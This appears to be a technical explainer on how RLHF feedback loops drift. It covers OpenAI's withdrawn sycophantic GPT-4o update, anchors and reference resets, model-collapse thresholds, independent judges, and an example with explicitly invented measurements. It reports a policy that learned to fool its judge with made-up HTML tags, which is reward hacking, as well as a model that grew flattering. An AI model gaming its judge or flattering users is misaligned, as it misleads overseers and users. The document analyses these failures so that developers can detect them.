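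The best-known case from a commercial product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company soon withdrew because the model had become sycophantic. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that several changes that looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company believed these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

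A modest change in the mixture can reverse a preference. Suppose the main reward is 1 point higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, while the ratings are 2 points higher for the flattering answer. The honest answer has the higher combined reward only if the ratings have less than a third of the total weight.

OpenAI released the model because of good results from trials with users, even though some testers had felt it was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Like the new reward, those trials relied partly on users' immediate reactions, so they were not an independent check on it. Flattery that won a thumbs-up during training could also win one in the trials.

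In this episode, user feedback moved a model in a bad direction in one round. OpenAI's accounts don't establish that flattery had changed what users wanted, or that a later round had learned from such a change. The company said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with answers that please people at first and disappoint them later, but it also gives the model more time to influence the judgement that determines its reward.

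## Holding a loop to its target, and telling when it drifts

Each round of a loop can add error from noise, a biased judge or users whose tastes the model has changed. Developers can limit the build-up by giving each round some evidence that earlier rounds could not have altered. Such an *anchor* might be an unchanged reference model or a set of human comparisons collected before training.

### What an anchor does to old errors

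Suppose each round gives a weight of w to the anchor and the remaining weight to what it inherits from the previous round. The error in the policy's log-odds then follows

next error = (1 − w) × current error + w × (anchor's error) + b + noise

where b is again the error that every round adds in the same direction. Take w = 0.1 and an anchor with no error of its own. Each round removes a tenth of the old error, so half of it has gone after about seven rounds. New errors keep arriving, and the total settles where the anchor removes as much as each round adds.

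If each round removes a tenth of the error and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error's variance v settles where v = 0.9² × v + 0.1². That gives v = 0.053, or a standard deviation of 0.23. With a constant bias of 0.05 per round, the error settles at 0.5, where the tenth removed each round equals the bias added. An error of 0.5 turns odds of 2 to 1 into 3.3 to 1.

| Weight of the anchor | Spread from the noise | Offset from the bias |
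|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 after 100 rounds, still growing | 5.0 after 100 rounds, still growing |
| 0.01 | settles at 0.71 | settles at 5.0 |
| 0.1 | settles at 0.23 | settles at 0.5 |
| 0.5 | settles at 0.12 | settles at 0.1 |

Weakening the anchor from 0.1 to 0.01 triples the spread from sampling noise but multiplies the offset from misspecification by ten. A light anchor may therefore be good enough against sampling noise but nearly useless against misspecification.

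No choice of the weight w corrects an error in the anchor. With b and the noise at zero, the loop's error settles at exactly the anchor's error. If the anchor overrates A by 0.39, the loop eventually overrates it by the same amount, and a smaller w only delays this.

An anchor can also be too weak to stop errors from growing. If the rest of the round multiplies errors by a, the anchored loop multiplies them by a × (1 − w), so errors shrink only when the anchor's weight w is greater than 1 − 1/a. For a = 1.2, w must be more than one sixth. At w = 0.1, errors would still double every nine rounds.

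### What to hold fixed

| Anchor | What it holds in place | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty to the original model | The policy's probabilities | Resists good changes as much as bad ones |
| Restarting from the original weights | The starting point of each optimisation | A full training run every round |
| Replayed human comparisons | The reward, on answers people have already judged | Little labour, but the answers become outdated |
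| New outside labels | The reward, on the policy's current answers | Labelling in every round |

The first two act on the policy. Restarting discards whatever the last policy's weights had picked up. This is why it helped Wolf and colleagues' policies recover and mostly stopped traits from growing in Roe and colleagues' experiments. But an error in the comparison data or the reward model remains after a restart, because the next policy learns it again.

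The last two act on the reward. Replay requires few extra resources, but the best share of replayed data varied widely between the two models Chen and colleagues tested. A replayed sample also keeps its sampling error permanently. If each round instead draws a new batch of the same size and gives it a weight of 0.1, the batches' errors partly cancel, leaving about 23% of a single batch's error, plus any bias the judges share.

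### Moving the reference model

Many developers replace the reference model during training with a recent copy of the policy. They call this a *reference reset*, although it moves the reference away from the original weights. The usual reason, given in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), is that the KL penalty can come to dominate the objective as training goes on, so the policy almost stops changing. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a loop that resets the reference every round and retrains the reward model on new answers plus 10% old data. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes a gradual version, which shifts the reference model's weights slightly towards the policy's after every training step.

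As in the closed loops with a moving reference, the penalty then limits each step but not the total distance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that k exact rounds on the same inferred reward lead to the policy that one round would reach with β/k. A similar rule holds when models train on whichever of their outputs people pick, without ever computing a reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that when people choose from a very large number of candidates, t rounds equal one round of RLHF with β = 1/t.

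Take the odd response from earlier, which scores 0.73 while everything else scores 0.5, and keep β at 0.1:

| Round | Share of odd responses | KL from the last policy (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.55 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.39 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.06 | 6.8 |

No step is longer than 0.55 nats, yet the policy ends up 6.8 nats from where it started. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so the total divergence after several steps in the same direction is much larger than the sum of the divergences for each step. The short step in round five could be mistaken for successful convergence, but by then the policy almost always gives the response with a target reward of 0.1.

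A second penalty, for leaving the original model, restores the limit. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies RLHF with more than one reference. Let β₀ be the price of leaving the original model and β₁ the price of leaving the latest one. With two answers, the new log-odds are

(A's lead + β₀ × original log-odds + β₁ × latest log-odds) / (β₀ + β₁)

This is an anchored loop with w = β₀/(β₀ + β₁). It converges to the same policy that a single penalty of β₀ towards the original model would produce, and β₁ affects only how fast it gets there. With β₀ = 0.1, the odd response's probability never exceeds 1%.

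There are still good reasons to move the reference. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. Basic policy-gradient training makes that response exponentially rare, even though the average reward rises throughout. The training signal for the best response then almost vanishes, so recovery takes exponentially many steps. A penalty for moving away from the original model does not prevent this, because it must be weak to allow a near-optimal final policy, and a weak penalty takes effect too late.

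Moving the reference allows a strong penalty at every step while progress accumulates. With exact rounds, the average reward after t rounds falls short of the maximum by at most β × ln(6)/t in this problem, or 0.018 after 100 rounds with β = 1. Real rounds are inexact, and Huang and colleagues note that their errors compound. The theorem guarantees nearly the same rate over 100 rounds if each round finishes within about 0.00000005 nats of its exact solution, though this condition is sufficient rather than necessary. More importantly, the theory assumes that the reward is correct. If it is wrong, the same theorem guarantees convergence to the best policy for that wrong reward.

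In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, moving the reference helped more than a lower β can explain. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. Moving the reference raised the win rate from 62% to 78% for Pythia 1B and from 54% to 70% for the smallest Qwen model. For a larger Qwen model, the win rate was about 82% either way. Lowering β instead gave roughly the same inferred rewards, but never matched the gold scores from moving the reference.

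Their explanation is that long training after each move of the reference settles the policy where small changes to its weights barely affect its reward, and that reward models are more accurate in such flat regions. In a second set of experiments, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, moving the reference beat keeping it fixed by half a point for the smallest model but lost by 3.6 points for the largest. Each run used a single reward model throughout, so these results show how to optimise one inferred reward more safely, but not what happens when the next reward comes from the resulting policy.

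### How much human data prevents collapse

Researchers have studied anchoring most closely in models that train on text or images from earlier models. Such models can gradually lose quality and variety, which is called *model collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when training uses only synthetic data, but that a high enough share of real data prevents it.

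Estimates of that share differ. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes proofs of stability when the share of clean data stays high, but also a result in which collapse persists even when clean and synthetic data are mixed. For language models, *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that performance held up with 10–20% synthetic data over one to three rounds and got worse as the synthetic share rose towards 50%.

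Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, describe the loop with an equation. If the training data gain μ human examples for every synthetic one, the model's distribution changes at the rate

(its samples − its distribution) + μ × (human distribution − its distribution) + training error

When the model samples at its natural temperature, the first bracket is zero. If there is also no training error, any μ above zero brings the model back to the human distribution.

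By contrast, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 multiplies the log-odds by 1.25. If people give two answers equally often, then under the equation the model stays near that even split only when μ is above 0.25, meaning that more than a fifth of the new data is human. The rule for anchored loops gives the same threshold, since 1 − 1/1.25 is 0.2.

The theorem Marchi and colleagues prove requires far more human data. For two equally common answers, natural sampling and no training error, it requires over eight human examples per synthetic one, although any positive number would be enough. If the rarest of many answers has a probability of 1%, it requires over 20,000. They conclude that earlier work understated the need for human data, because ordinary distance makes distributions over many outcomes look closer than they are. Their threshold is certainly safe, but less human data can be enough.

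These ratios carry over to inferred rewards only loosely. In collapse research, the human distribution is the target, and human examples are samples from it. RLHF, by contrast, is supposed to move the policy away from its original distribution, and ordinary human text doesn't show which of two answers is better. Human comparisons take the place of real data in RLHF, and a ratio of human to synthetic text gives no guidance on how many are needed.

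The closest results concern loops in which people select the training data. Ferbach and colleagues show that training only on the outputs people choose moves the model towards the highest-reward outputs, until all its outputs have the same reward. Mixing in fixed reference data limits how far the model moves from its starting point and still raises the reward. In an experiment on small images that used a classifier's confidence in place of human choices, the loop amplified the classifier's biases.

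Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, give a threshold for the reference share, α. If people choose among K candidates, one round multiplies the distance between two policies by at most

K × (1 − α)

Convergence is therefore guaranteed when reference data make up more than half of the mixture for K = 2 candidates, or more than three quarters for K = 4, the number of images Midjourney offers its users. It is an open question whether smaller shares also suffice for finite K. With unlimited candidates, any positive share is enough if the original model sometimes produces the best outputs.

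This still isn't reward inference, because the choices come directly from people whose preferences stay fixed on average. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers the case where some of the choices are malicious, and there the expected reward may oscillate instead of rising.

### Checks from outside the loop

A loop's reward can't show that the reward itself is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with a second model of the same size as the judge. Even though the judge could see the correct answers, training without a penalty cut the policy's test accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. In a run with a smaller policy, the judge's scores climbed while accuracy peaked early and fell, because the policy had learned to add brackets and made-up HTML tags that misled the judge. A simple program that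 compared final answers was enough to detect the problem.

The most useful check is therefore a judge that plays no part in training. If developers use it to pick the best of many saved models, they favour models that it happens to overrate, and they need yet another judge for the final test. Independence of this kind doesn't remove common mistakes:

inferred reward = target reward + shared error + reward model's own error

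judge's score = target reward + shared error + judge's own error

Subtracting one score from the other cancels any error they share and leaves only the errors they don't. If both scores overrate flattery by the same amount, the difference won't show it, however large that amount is. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, so a program that checks facts or an expert with more time is a better check than a second reward model.

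Comparing whole distributions of scores, as Wolf and colleagues did, can reveal errors that cancel out in the average. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, but the reward overrates ten of them by 2 and underrates the rest by 0.02. The average error is almost zero, yet with β = 0.5, one exact round raises the share of those ten answers from 1% to about 36%. Developers also need to compare scores answer by answer, because two scorers can produce identical distributions while ranking the answers in opposite orders.

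Length and variety take little compute to track and don't depend on a judge. In Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, sentence length showed a change that was largely absent from the coherence scores. *Perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts text poorly, can mislead because it can fall when text becomes repetitive, so Roe and colleagues also measured it on short blocks without the earlier context. The *branching factor*, roughly the number of likely continuations at each token, first rose as the planted trait grew, then dropped in runs that lost coherence. An alarm set only for falling variety would have missed the early growth. A model can also become more flattering without any change in length or variety.

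Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the size of the policy's gradient as a warning sign during training, because it jumped when the model began to exploit its judge. They caution that a reward can also be wrong in a flat region, where the gradient would stay small.

### Starting two loops from different rewards

None of these checks measures whether the loop makes errors grow. Zhao and colleagues' theory suggests one that does. They prove that with K = 2 and 60% reference data, changing the reward by up to 0.1 for any output never changes the probability of any set of outputs by more than 10 percentage points, however many rounds follow. Without reference data, a tiny change can lead to completely different outcomes. If A's reward is 1 and B's is 0.99, endless rounds put everything on A, but adding 0.02 to B's reward puts everything on B. (With β = 1, a lead of 0.01 needs about 460 exact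 rounds to reach odds of 100 to 1, so a short experiment would miss this.)

A practical version has three steps:

1. Copy the first inferred reward and add a known error, such as 0.5 extra for answers that contain a numbered list.
2. Run both loops with the same settings, refitting the reward as usual from the second round.
3. After each round, measure how often each policy uses numbered lists on a fixed set of prompts, and take the difference in log-odds.

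Subtracting one loop's error equation from the other's gives

next gap = (amplification factor) × current gap + difference in noise

If the gap between the two loops goes from 0.50 to 0.40, the factor is about 0.8. Comparing the loops' policies is better than comparing their rewards, since reward ambiguity can keep two rewards apart even when they produce the same behaviour. The starting gap has to be large, because noise of 0.1 in each loop adds 0.14 to the gap every round. An extra pair of loops that differ only in random seed would show how much of the gap is noise.

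The bias b and the anchor's error drop out of the equation, so two loops can converge on the same wrong policy. The test also covers only the error that the developers planted. Another error might grow, and even the same one might behave differently if it were larger. In majority voting, for instance, a small push doesn't change which answer leads, but a large enough one makes the other answer win permanently.

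### Reading four rounds

The measurements below are invented. The loop penalises departures from the original model (β₀ = 0.1) and from the latest policy (β₁ = 0.4), and one AI model labels new comparisons every round. A separate AI judge compares the policy with the original model.

| Invented measurements | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average inferred reward | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
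| Wins on 1,000 prompts | 50% | 62% | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| Wins in 300 pairs of similar length | 50% | 60% | 62% | 57% | 50% |
| Average length (words) | 180 | 240 | 290 | 325 | 355 |
| KL from the last policy (nats) | – | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| KL from the original (nats) | 0 | 4.0 | 13 | 24 | 35 |
| Gap between two perturbed loops (log-odds) | – | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

All four rounds look successful when measured by the inferred reward. The overall win rate under the separate judge doesn't improve after the second round, and its drop from 66% to 65% is well within chance. Among answers of similar length, though, the win rate falls from 62% to 50%, about three times the standard error of the difference. The judge apparently shares the inferred reward's bias toward long answers, which keeps most of the decline from showing in the overall win rate.

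Every round has pushed the policy in much the same direction, since the four steps add up to only 9 nats but the policy is 35 nats from the original. The last three rows still look like those of a stable loop. The steps are getting shorter, and the gap shrinks by a fifth each round, as expected when w is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. If the steps go on shrinking at this rate, the policy will settle about 100 nats from the original.

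This pattern points to a constant bias rather than a growing error. Starting from a different reward would produce the same result, and more labels from the same AI model would only give a more precise estimate of its preference for length. The developers should go back to the policy from round two and have people compare answers of similar length. If wins among similar-length pairs still fall after that, something other than length is wrong with the reward, and they will have to read the answers to find it.
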